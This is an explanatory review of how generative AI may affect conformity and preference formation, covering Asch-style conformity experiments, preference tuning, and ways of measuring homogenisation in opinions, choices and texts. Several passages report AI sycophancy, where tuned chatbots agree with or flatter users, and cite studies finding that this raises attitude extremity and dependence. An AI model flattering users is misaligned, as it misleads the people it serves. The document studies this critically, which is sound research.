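# How generative AI affects social conformity and the formation of people's preferences

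## What conformity, narrowing and preference formation mean

Social conformity is a change in a person's judgments, statements or actions that brings them closer to other people's. Psychologists have studied it experimentally since the early twentieth century, usually by showing one person the opinions of a group. Generative AI, which produces text, images and other material on request, is a new source of influence because a handful of systems now help a large part of the world's population write, look things up and make decisions. Researchers disagree about how this affects people's opinions and tastes, including the direction of the effect.

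ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026, according to Adam Fry, who is responsible for consumer products at OpenAI, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). Much of what they do with it is close to seeking advice. In data up to July 2025, three-quarters of conversations concerned practical guidance, information or writing, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, and 49% of messages were "asking", meaning the user wanted information or clarification rather than a finished piece of work. Practical guidance made up about 29% of the total, and information and writing 24% each, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Those shares are more than a year old, but the same three topics still led in OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), and asking was still the largest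 category outside work. These are all shares of messages or conversations, so they don't show how many people take advice from ChatGPT or how often anyone follows it.

### Asch's experiments

The classic evidence on conformity comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) describes his experiment, in which seven to nine male students sat in a classroom and matched a line on one card to the line of the same length among three on another. The two wrong lines were off by between three quarters of an inch and an inch and three quarters. The students called out their answers in seating order. All but one were working for Asch, and the real subject sat near the end of the row, so he heard nearly everyone else answer first. On 12 of the 18 rounds, the others all gave the same wrong answer.

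The 123 real subjects went along with the wrong answer in 36.8% of those rounds. People who judge such lines alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time.

The full table in *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) shows that nearly two-thirds of answers stayed correct even when the rest of the group unanimously gave a wrong one. Of the 123 subjects, 29 never gave a wrong answer, the median subject gave three out of a possible twelve, and 27% followed the group eight times or more. These results don't really support the common retelling that everyone caves in easily. The average conformity rate of about a third describes rather few of the subjects, and studies that report only an average shift may hide similar variation.

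Asch also varied the size of the group. Subjects made errors in 3.6% of rounds with one opponent, 13.6% with two and 31.8% with three. Adding more opponents, up to fifteen, made little further difference. Beyond three, unanimity mattered much more than numbers. When one other person gave the right answers, the subject's errors fell by three quarters. Errors also fell, to 9%, when that person disagreed with the majority but gave answers that were even more wrong. Hearing somebody disagree seems to have freed people to report what they saw, whether or not the dissenter was right.

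Asch's result has held up reasonably well. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 202 usable subjects at the University of Bern and found an error rate of 33%, or 25% when each correct answer earned a Swiss franc. They also cite an average of 25% across 44 earlier replications, so Asch's own figure is on the high side. In a second task, the group answered yes or no to five political questions. When the group said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of subjects agreed, compared with 29% when the group said the opposite. Across the five questions, the average gap was 38 percentage points. The questions were mild, and many of the students had perhaps given them little thought. They also answered aloud in front of strangers, so their answers don't show whether any of them privately changed their minds.

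### Why people go along

When Asch interviewed his subjects afterwards, those who had yielded gave different reasons. Some had quickly decided that they were wrong and the group was right. Others went along so as not to spoil the experimenter's results. Others, more troubled, took their disagreement with the group as a sign of some defect in themselves, which they felt they had to hide.

In 1955, Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* distinguished two kinds of social influence, and psychologists still use its terms. *Informational influence* leads people to accept what someone else reports as evidence about reality, as when a tourist follows the crowd towards the baggage carousel. *Normative influence* leads people to conform to others' positive expectations, mostly to win acceptance or avoid disapproval. A teenager who takes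 up smoking because his friends smoke is probably under normative influence.

To separate the two, Deutsch and Gerard reran Asch's experiment in several versions. Subjects who sat face to face with the accomplices made an average of 7.08 errors out of a possible 24. Subjects who sat behind partitions, pressed buttons and saw the others' supposed answers as lights on a panel averaged 5.92. Another group also sat behind partitions, but the experimenters told them that they were a team and that the most accurate teams would win theatre tickets. They averaged 12.47 errors, even though the prize was for accuracy. About half of them mentioned, without prompting, a sense of obligation to the team.

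Deutsch and Gerard took the errors subjects still made behind partitions as a sign that people also use others' judgements as information. They admitted that many subjects hadn't grasped that their answers were anonymous, so the 5.92 errors are not a clean measure of informational influence. Settling on an answer beforehand had a bigger effect, making subjects much harder to sway. When they wrote down their own answer before seeing anyone else's, errors in the face-to-face version fell from 7.08 to 1.67 if they left the sheet unsigned and later threw it away, and to 2.52 if they signed it and handed it in.

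Deutsch and Gerard also wrote that much the same process can take place when a person deals with "a measuring or computing machine". Someone who misjudges two lines in an optical illusion may well change his mind after learning that a trusted instrument gives another answer, and it would be hard to attribute that to a wish for the instrument's approval. By the same reasoning, the influence on a person alone with a chatbot should be mainly informational. Deutsch and Gerard added that influence between person and machine would probably run only one way, which fits today's systems less well because developers train them on people's reactions.

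Conformity can be *public compliance*, where a person changes what they say or do in front of others but not their private view, or *private acceptance*, where the view itself changes. Informational influence normally leads to private acceptance, according to OpenTextBC's textbook chapter *Chapter 6. Influencing and Conforming*, whereas normative influence can stop at compliance. When Asch let 14 subjects write their answers down while the group still spoke aloud, errors fell to 12.5%, about a third of the usual rate. Most of the conformity in the main experiment therefore probably depended on having to answer aloud. But the sample was tiny, and 13 of the 14 assumed that the experimenter would compare their sheet with the group's answers, so even the written answers were not fully private.

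If AI's influence is mostly informational, it may change people's private opinions, and they would have no group pressure to attribute the change to.

### Preferences that people form while choosing

Tastes have no correct answer, unlike the length of a line, so it is less obvious what it means to move someone away from their "own" preference. In *The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 review of two decades of experiments, Slovic argued that people build many of their preferences when someone asks for them, rather than consulting preferences they already hold. He thought the research best fitted the baseball umpire in an old joke who says that pitches are nothing until he calls them, rather than the umpire who calls them as he sees them or the one who calls them as they are.

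His main evidence is the *preference reversal*. In a Las Vegas casino, Slovic and his colleague Sarah Lichtenstein offered gamblers two bets:

- an 11 in 12 chance to win 12 chips, with a 1 in 12 chance to lose 24;
- a 2 in 12 chance to win 79 chips, with a 10 in 12 chance to lose 5.

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average: (11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) for the safer one and (2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) for the riskier one. When the gamblers chose between them, they split about evenly. When they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they put a higher price on the riskier one about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the riskier one. Which bet they preferred therefore depended on how they were asked. Slovic's explanation is that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, usually not far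 enough, whereas people who choose pay more attention to the odds.

Economists disliked this finding and spent years trying to eliminate the effect. Raising the stakes didn't work, but some eventually succeeded in markets where people traded repeatedly, saw the results and lost a lot of money when their choices were inconsistent. This limits Slovic's claim and suggests that preferences become more stable with practice and feedback. People rarely get much practice or feedback when choosing a holiday, a wedding speech or a position on a new law.

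A default (the option that takes effect if a person does nothing), the first example that comes to mind, or other people's opinions can also influence people at the moment of choice. Early psychologists reported that they could raise or lower people's rating of a literary passage by attributing it to a different author. Asch was wary of those studies because the subjects may have given the answers they thought good subjects should give.

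Simon et al. (2008) found that preferences that had shifted while people were making a decision were back at their starting point a week later, and in one experiment within 15 minutes. They concluded that people build preferences to serve the decision at hand, without committing themselves to the same preferences in the next one. One session with a chatbot may therefore have little lasting effect on a person's tastes. But a tool that people use for every decision can influence each choice even if its effects don't last.

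### How a chatbot produces an answer

A *language model* is a program that takes a text and computes how likely each word or word fragment it can produce is to come next. The software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training, in which developers run the model over a very large collection of writing and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to whatever actually came next. At this stage, the model continues a text in the ways that were common in that collection.

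Such a model is good at continuing text but not very reliable at answering questions, so developers add *preference tuning*. In a typical version, people mark the better of two answers to the same request, and developers adjust the model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. The raters' tastes therefore influence the answers other people receive. Preference tuning can also encourage *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user.

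Two strangers who type the same question into the same system start from the same probabilities, although the random picking gives them different wording. *Personalisation* changes this by adapting answers to the individual user. Software often does this with *chat memory*, saving facts or passages from earlier conversations and adding them to the text that the model processes before it answers. Someone who once mentioned being vegetarian then gets different dinner suggestions, even though the model itself can be the same for everyone.

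### Where AI enters people's choices

These systems can affect what people say and want in four main ways. The least noticeable is *suggested text*, where a writing tool offers the next few words or a whole draft and the user accepts, edits or ignores it. The user may not have wanted an opinion from the tool, and often sees the suggestion before settling on a view.

*Advice in conversation* is more open. The user asks, the chatbot answers, usually with reasons, and the user can argue back.

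People can also *delegate* a choice to an agent, an AI system that takes actions such as searching, booking or buying on their behalf. They may see only a shortlist, or only the purchase, so their choices can become narrower even if their tastes don't change.

Finally, AI can *edit what people say to each other*, such as by polishing a message or drafting a reply. This affects the reader as well as the writer, because people judge what others think from what they write. If software has shifted ten colleagues' messages in the same direction, an eleventh may see a consensus that the software partly created. Normative influence can then return, because the reader is conforming to people, or to what they seem to think.

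### Narrowing, and the puzzle

"Narrowing" can mean less variety between people or less variety within one person's choices, and both are easily confused with a shift in average opinion. Suppose a hundred people rate a proposed tax from 0 to 10. If AI advice raises every rating by one point, opinion has shifted, but people differ from one another as much as before. If it raises the low ratings and lowers the high ones, the average may not change, but people differ less, which is called *homogenisation*. A listener who used to play jazz, metal and opera and now plays only jazz has narrowed her own choices. If her neighbour has narrowed to metal, the two may have less in common than before.

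The two main worries about AI conflict in that last case. One is that a few systems, trained on much the same writing and tuned to broadly popular taste, will make people more alike. The other is that systems that adapt to each user will harden each person in a separate view. Both could be true for different people or different tasks, but not for the same people and the same opinions.

Researchers take three broad positions. The homogenisation view is that people who rely on the same few AI systems come to write, think and choose more alike. The reinforcement view is that AI mostly reinforces what each person already believes and likes. The learning view is that people converge mostly because they are learning from better information, or that the convergence will correct itself.

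## How researchers measure narrowing and reinforcement

To test these views, researchers have to measure how varied people's texts, choices and opinions are, and how far apart people who began on opposite sides end up. They can do this in several ways, which can produce different results for the same people.

### Opinions: the spread and the gap

Researchers usually measure the variety of survey answers by their *spread*, or standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. It doesn't depend on who gave which answer. The *gap* is the average final answer of people who first leaned one way minus the average final answer of people who first leaned the other way, so calculating it requires knowing which side each person favoured at the start.

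Suppose four people rate their support for a policy at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two supporters average 0.7 and the two opponents 0.3, so the gap is 0.4. Here are three things that might happen after they consult an AI:

| What happens | Scores | Average | Spread | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.4 |
| All rise by 0.1 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.4 |
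| All move halfway to 0.6 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.2 |
| Each moves 0.1 away from the middle | 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.6 |

If a persuasion study reports only the average, readers can't tell whether people converged. For example, if the average for four people rises from 0.5 to 0.55, each person could have moved halfway to 0.6, which would halve the differences between them, or each could have risen by 0.05, which would leave those differences unchanged.

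The gap can also shrink while the spread stays the same. If the people at 0.4 and 0.6 swap places, both change sides and the gap halves to 0.2, but the spread stays at 0.22 because the group still holds the same set of positions. So a smaller gap shows that people moved away from their first leaning, on average, but not necessarily that they became more alike.

The gap measure comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, whose participants said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI or didn't, and then decided. The two economists fitted this equation:

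Choice = α + β₀ · Up + β₁ · (AI × Up) + β₂ · (AI × Down) + ε

"Up" is 1 for people who first leaned towards the higher answer and 0 for everyone else, "Down" is the reverse, and "AI" is 1 for people who chatted. The last term, ε, is the variation the other terms don't explain. Without AI, people who leaned down choose α on average, and the gap between the two sides is β₀. AI changes the average choice by β₁ for people who leaned up and by β₂ for people who leaned down, so it changes the gap by β₁ − β₂. The two sides converge if this change is negative and diverge if it is positive. If AI moves both sides up equally, β₁ and β₂ cancel out.

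The measure records only which way people first leaned, so it groups those who had nearly made up their minds with those who had barely started to think.

### Choices: entropy and popularity

Films and podcasts don't lie on a scale from 0 to 1. To study the choices that AI agents make on people's behalf, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, used two other measures. *Normalised Shannon entropy* measures how evenly one person's picks fall across categories:

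H = −(Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ) / log₂ k

Here pᵢ is the share of picks in category i, and k is the number of categories. The score is 0 if all the picks are in one category and 1 if they are spread evenly.

Suppose someone picks 50 films: 30 action films, 10 comedies, 5 dramas, 5 science fiction films and no documentaries. The shares are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. The top of the fraction is 1.57 (an empty category adds nothing) and log₂ 5 is 2.32, so the score is 0.68. Ten films of each kind would score 1. The top of the fraction also gives an *effective number* of categories. Two to the power of 1.57 is just under 3, so these picks are about as varied as an even spread over three categories.

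The score depends on which categories count as available. If documentaries are not counted as a category, the same fifty films score 0.79. Entropy also doesn't reflect which categories the person chose. Someone who swapped all her action films for documentaries would still score 0.68, although her taste had changed a lot. Two people who both score 0.68 may have all their choices in common or none, so entropy measures the variety in one person's choices but not the differences between people.

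*Inverse popularity* comes closer to measuring how far a person stands out. Matz and colleagues counted how many people in their data followed each Facebook page, took the median across a person's pages, and reversed the scale so that rarer tastes scored higher. Eminem's page had 12,353 followers and Edith Piaf's had 69. The median keeps one hugely popular page from dominating the score, but it also means that a few eccentric picks among many popular ones barely count. Also, if an AI sent everyone to the same little-known film, everyone's choices would look more distinctive even as the group became more alike.

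### Texts: the similarity of embeddings

An *embedding* is a list of numbers, typically hundreds or thousands, that a language model computes from a text. Developers train the model so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If you treat each list as an arrow in space, the *cosine similarity* of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Researchers average the cosine similarity over all pairs of texts in a group, and a higher average suggests a more uniform group.

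Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, define diversity as the average of 1 minus the similarity of two texts. (If similarity is 1 for identical items and 0 for all others, this is the Gini–Simpson index, the chance that two randomly drawn items differ.) They also derive how diversity changes with the share x of people who use AI:

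D(x) = (1 − x)² · D(alone) + x² · D(AI) + 2x(1 − x) · D(between)

The three terms cover pairs of writers in which neither, both or one used AI. Suppose diversity is 0.6 among people writing alone and 0.4 among AI users, and the average difference between an unaided and an aided text is 0.7. If a fifth of people use AI, diversity is 0.62, slightly higher than with no AI, but it falls to 0.4 if everyone uses it. So an experiment that only compares diversity in an all-AI group and a no-AI group doesn't show what happens when only some people use AI.

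It is hard to say what counts as high similarity. Jiang and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that language models form an "Artificial Hivemind", treated 0.8 as a sign of convergence and compared it with the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts, about 0.11. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used a stricter baseline, pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs already had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Some convergence remained, since Jiang's same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. But nobody had measured how similar people's answers to the same prompts would be. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but dropped it because they suspected that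 AI had written most of them.

Embeddings also mix up ideas and wording. *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) acknowledges that its embedding measures can't distinguish new concepts from new words for an old one. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write like a poet known for startling imagery, one embedding measure of variety nearly tripled, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. But in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), embedding scores agreed with expert judges 81% to 87% of the time about which of two sets was more diverse. I take this to mean that embeddings are decent at ranking sets of texts by diversity and much worse at showing how large a difference is.

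Text length is a more serious problem. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments to various lengths. With one widely used embedding model, average similarity rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150, although the writers and topics were the same. Of two models designed for comparing sentences, one was nearly unaffected and the other was affected even more. Measures based on repeated words have the same weakness. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) found that longer human texts looked less diverse, and suggested cutting all texts to the same length as a crude fix.

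### What each research design can show

A good measure still doesn't reveal what caused a change. That depends on the design of the study.

| Design | Cause | Persistence | Real life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised experiment with a no-AI group | Strong evidence about the effect of using AI | Only if researchers follow people up | Limited by artificial tasks |
| Randomised experiment comparing two AIs | Strong evidence about the difference between the AIs, none about using AI at all | Only if researchers follow people up | Limited by artificial tasks |
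| Before-and-after survey without a control group | Weak, because answers also change for other reasons | Good if the survey runs for months | Good if people use AI as they normally would |
| Time series around ChatGPT's release | Weak, because much else changed too | Covers years, but often different people | Good, though it's often unknown who used AI |
| Audit of models alone | None about people | None about people | Shows what users may receive |
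| Simulation with models playing people | Only within the simulation | Only within the simulation | Depends on how closely the models match people |

Randomisation is valuable here partly because it makes up for weak measures. Liu and Shu reanalysed a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which some short-story writers received an idea from AI. The AI-assisted stories were more alike under all three embedding models, including the one that had done badly with Reddit comments. But one common correction, which subtracts the average embedding and rescales what is left, reversed the result. How researchers process embeddings can therefore matter even in a well-designed experiment.

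Time series are much more fragile, because changes in the length of texts can look like changes in their similarity. An earlier study by Liu found that comments by right-wing users of a Reddit forum became more alike after late 2022, relative to their previous trend, while comments by left-wing users of another forum changed far less. Liu and Shu tested this finding by replacing every comment with a random one of similar length, from any user and any date. The scrambled data reproduced 81% of the difference between the two groups. The right-wing users' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking, which showed up as a break in the similarity trend. On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, answers grew longer after ChatGPT's release, and length alone accounted for the entire apparent increase in homogeneity on two technical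 sites.

News events and changes in membership can also distort measures of similarity. In the weeks of major political events, comments became more alike because people were discussing the same thing, not because they were discussing it in the same way. In one forum, users who first commented after December 2022 wrote 73% of each camp's later comments, so comparing comments from before and after that date largely meant comparing different people. Liu and Shu reviewed 12 studies that tracked similarity over time and could not confirm that any had adjusted for length. I would therefore put little weight on a rise in similarity after 2022 unless the researchers had ruled out length as the cause.

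Audits are useful for finding out what a model tends to offer, especially when they include a human comparison. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports that AI-generated ideas were less diverse than human ones in all five of its datasets, one of which included 1,710 responses from GPT-4 and 1,781 from people. The effect sizes ranged from 0.38 to 5.5 standard deviations, too widely for a single figure to describe the difference. Audits also don't measure how people reject, combine and rewrite what a model gives them.

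The people in simulations are often too alike to begin with, so a simulated society may look homogenised before anyone in it has talked to an AI. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared real survey answers with those of language models given descriptions of the respondents. In three of four datasets, the models' answers had only 49% to 63% of the spread of the human answers. In the fourth, on political attitudes, the spread was about right. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier work in which synthetic samples matched human averages but varied too little.

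Widening the spread of a model's answers to match people's doesn't necessarily make the simulation more accurate. Additional training on people's real answers raised one model's spread from 63% of the human level to 93%, but the model became worse at predicting how particular people differed from the average.

### Changes that look like influence

Some apparent convergence would happen without AI. People who give an extreme answer one day tend to give a milder one the next time, partly because chance made the first answer extreme. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. In one of Ahn and colleagues' datasets, people answered the same questions twice, a median of about four weeks apart. Noise that didn't repeat made up 38.8% of the variance in how individuals differed from the average answer. With that much noise, we would expect the gap of 0.4 in the four-person example to shrink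 to about 0.24 even if nothing influenced people's answers. The spread would stay about the same, since other people would happen to give more extreme answers the second time. Researchers can detect this shrinkage by including a no-AI group, where it also occurs. With a simple before-and-after survey, they would mistake it for an effect of the AI.

Before-and-after measurement works much better with random assignment. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked participants to state their support for gun control and how certain they were before randomly assigning them, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*.

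The ends of a scale can also produce false convergence. Suppose something pushes all four people up by 0.4 on a scale that stops at 1. They end at 0.6, 0.8, 1 and 1, and the gap falls from 0.4 to 0.3, although everyone got the same push. Random noise can have a similar effect, because someone at the end of the scale can only move inwards. Conlon and Schwardmann found some evidence of this in their yes-or-no tasks, but people's choices in most of the other tasks were far from either end.

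Choosing what to compare a flattering AI with is also difficult. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how such an AI affects people's willingness to repair a conflict. In one type of experiment, they compared it with an AI they had told to be critical, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. Conlon and Schwardmann object that this comparison doesn't show how people would have decided without AI. If willingness to apologise averaged 5 out of 7 without AI, 5 after flattery and 6 after criticism, the flattering AI would look harmful by one point, even though it had no effect and the critical one helped.

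*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) uses a neutral AI as its main comparison. This isolates the effect of agreement better than a no-AI group would, but it doesn't show the overall effect of using AI. Comparison with a no-AI group shows that overall effect but can't separate the effect of agreement from that of information or extra time to think. Conlon and Schwardmann's design can address both questions because it includes an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one and no chatbot.

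Even that experiment measured decisions right after conversations of at most four minutes. The shifts that Simon and colleagues measured disappeared within a week, so a single-session experiment could overstate AI's long-term effect, or understate it if effects build up with daily use.

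## The case that AI makes people more alike

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, give the fullest statement of the homogenisation view. They argue that language models learn to reproduce whatever is frequent in their training data, and that developers narrow the output further when they tune the models for quality. Hundreds of millions of people then use the same few models. The models' output enters these people's speech and writing, and later the training data of new models. Each user may write better while users as a group become more alike.

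Schools, books and search engines also spread common ideas, but Sourati and colleagues think these sources leave more room for variation than chatbots do. A pupil who learns a method has to fit it to what she already knows and apply it herself, whereas a chatbot can supply the finished argument, including the wording.

### Language, perspective and reasoning

They apply this argument to three kinds of variety, starting with language. When researchers had language models polish Reddit posts, news articles, abstracts and personal essays, the texts became more alike in complexity, and an author's politics, personality, gender and age became harder to predict from them. Polishing could also hide early signs of Alzheimer's disease from a doctor, since people at risk may drop articles such as "the", repeat themselves and misspell words.

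Studies gave GPT-3.5 questionnaires about values a thousand times, with settings meant to make its answers vary, but the answers varied much less than people's. Telling a model to speak as a member of some group doesn't reliably solve this, and can produce a caricature. When one model was asked for a visually impaired person's thoughts on immigration, its answer began with a remark about not being able to visually observe the US-Mexican border.

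The evidence about reasoning is the weakest. How people reason varies between cultures. For example, Menominee children in North America often group animals by shared habitat, whereas European-American children tend to group them by biological category. Developers have mostly optimised models to reach correct answers through explicit, step-by-step reasoning. Such reasoning can make models perform worse. In one task, it made GPT-4o four times slower to learn vehicle labels that followed a simple rule with a few exceptions. For evidence about people rather than models, Sourati and colleagues cite brainstorming experiments and a study of brain activity during essay writing, but neither measures whether people have come to reason in the same way.

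### Why variety matters, and when it doesn't

The main philosophical authority for this case is John Stuart Mill, who wrote in *On Liberty* that a person can approach knowledge of a whole subject only by hearing what "persons of every variety of opinion" say about it. The practical argument is that groups judge less accurately when their members make similar errors. Suppose a hundred people guess the weight of an ox and each is typically off by 50 kg. If their errors are unrelated, most of them cancel out, and the average guess is typically off by only 5 kg. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because everyone consulted the same source, the average is typically off by about 36 kg.

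Sourati and colleagues also say that groups of people who reason differently "consistently outperform" groups of the most able individuals. This claim is too strong. They cite a 2004 mathematical model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who say in their paper's title only that diverse groups "can" do better.

They concede that standardisation has benefits. Too much variety makes it harder to communicate and coordinate. A standard language can reduce prejudice against people who speak a nonstandard dialect, and writing that reveals less about its author gives some protection against surveillance and discrimination.

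*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) offers a way to tell harmless standardisation from the harmful kind. In its model, each writer chooses how far to conform to an AI's style, from 0 to 1. Conforming brings a reward b but has a cost in authenticity c, and writers also value distinctiveness by an amount θ. If all writers are in the same position, they behave as follows:

- If b is no greater than θ, nobody conforms and nothing is lost.
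- If b is between θ and 2θ, everyone conforms by (b − θ)/(b + c − θ), although they would be better off as a group if nobody did.
- If b is above 2θ, some conformity is worthwhile, but people overdo it.

With b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 2, for instance, everyone chooses 0.5, although the best level for the group is 0. This happens because a writer who conforms gets the whole reward, while others bear part of the loss of variety. Nobody has measured these quantities, so we can't use the model to determine which case we are in. Judging by the model, the answer probably differs between, say, tax forms and poems.

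### How training narrows a model's answers

A model can learn from frequent patterns and still be as varied as its data. If a tenth of love poems mention roses, a model that matched its data perfectly would mention roses in a tenth of its love poems. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that early training aims at roughly this kind of match. Most of the narrowing must therefore come from something else, most likely preference tuning.

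In a common form of preference tuning, the best solution gives each answer y this probability:

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

Here p₀ is the answer's probability before tuning, r is a score that predicts how much raters would like the answer, and β controls how closely the model has to stay to its earlier behaviour. Suppose that two answers, A and B, were equally likely before tuning and that 60% of raters prefer A. In the usual model of ratings, A's score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If β is 1, the tuned model gives A 60% of the time, matching the share of raters who prefer it. If β is 0.1, A becomes about 58 times as likely as B, and the model gives it 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves more generally that when groups of raters disagree, the tuned model produces the majority's favourite far more often than the majority's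 share would justify.

Raters' taste adds to the effect. Even when two answers are equally correct, people tend to prefer the one the untuned model was more likely to produce, which is usually the more conventional one. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), collecting more ratings doesn't remove this bias, because even a perfect predictor of raters' preferences would reproduce it.

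Developers usually tune a model with software that predicts how people would rate its answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared such software's scores with 31,250 human judgements of answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each item. The scores matched people's average ratings less well when the answers were about equally good or when people disagreed about them. Tuning may therefore favour one answer where people would have been just as happy with several.

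Researchers disagree about when the narrowing begins. Before preference tuning, developers usually do *supervised fine-tuning*, training the model on example requests and answers. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) reports that outputs were already strikingly similar after this stage. But *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work in which variety survived fine-tuning and fell during preference tuning. By the end, 40% to 79% of the questions in one test set each got answers with only one meaning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that fine-tuning can leave a model either too narrow or too varied, depending on the model and the data. The examples clearly matter. Researchers traced one open model's habit of writing about lighthouses and someone called Elias to 3,053 stories in the data its developers used after the first stage of training.

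*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points to overlapping collections of web text, similar designs and similar tuning methods as reasons why models from different companies resemble one another. Developers also train models on other models' output. One version of Olmo 3, an open model, learned to reason from about 2.3 million worked examples written by two other models, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026).

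### How alike the models are

Models sometimes agree simply because they both answer correctly. If two models each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on about 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any claim that models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement researchers expect to begin with, and on which models and questions they choose. Open-ended requests are a better test of whether AI narrows the range of answers because they have no single right answer.

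Jiang and colleagues took 100 such requests from real chat logs and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. In 79% of model-request pairs, the average similarity among the model's own answers was above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some answers shared exact phrases. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

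Schaeffer and colleagues, whose stricter baseline explained much of this similarity, also re-examined its most famous example, a request for a metaphor about time. They collected 750 answers from 15 models, and 80.5% compared time to a river. But the rest included comparisons to sculptors, pickpockets and glaciers, and time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested. People might well have favoured the river too, since it is among the oldest human metaphors for time.

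Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, did have a human comparison. They gave three creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. Participants listed unusual uses for everyday objects, wrote chains of associated words, and named ten words as unrelated as possible. For the main comparison, Wenger and Kenett used only seven of the models, each from a different developer. They measured the average distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between two participants' answers:

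| Test | Distance between models | Distance between people | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.459 | 0.738 | 2.2 |
| Word chains | 0.534 | 0.835 | 2.0 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 | 1.4 |

These differences are very large, and poor performance by the models doesn't explain them. The models' individual answers scored slightly higher than people's for originality on two tests and lower on the third. Text length doesn't seem to explain the differences either. In the test that asked for unrelated words, everyone had to name the same number, and when Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word answers in the first test, the effect size was still 1.1. Five versions of Meta's Llama differed from each other about as much as models from unrelated companies did, so picking models from different developers also made little difference.

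The models in that study are now old. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tracked the trend across 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, comparing only models from different providers. On the unusual-uses test, the average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the 100 open-ended requests, it fell much less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The researchers didn't adjust for length, so some of the decline could come from newer models writing longer answers.

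### More variety than before, but less than a web search

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the University of Copenhagen, found a trend in the other direction. The researchers asked 27 systems about 155 topics, using 200 differently worded prompts for each. They used software to break the 1.7 million answers into 70 million factual claims and group those that meant the same thing, then calculated the effective number of different claims per topic.

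That number rose over about three years in every model family except Qwen. GPT-5 had the highest, at 2,621, but the top 40 Google results for the same topics reached 3,110, or 18.7% more, and the method probably understated the gap. Giving models web pages to draw on raised the variety of their output by about 70% on average. Larger models produced less varied output than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more.

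Both trends can be real. Wright and colleagues measured how many different facts one system gives when people ask in many ways, whereas Patel and colleagues measured how similar different systems' answers are to the same creative request. Each system could give a wider range of facts while the systems' answers to creative requests, such as suggesting uses for a brick, become more alike.

In the University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), Wright says that people are largely exposed to the same information over and over. His study can't establish that, because it didn't observe any users. Hardly anyone reads forty web pages on a topic or asks a chatbot about it in two hundred ways, so someone who used to click on the first search result may see no less variety now.

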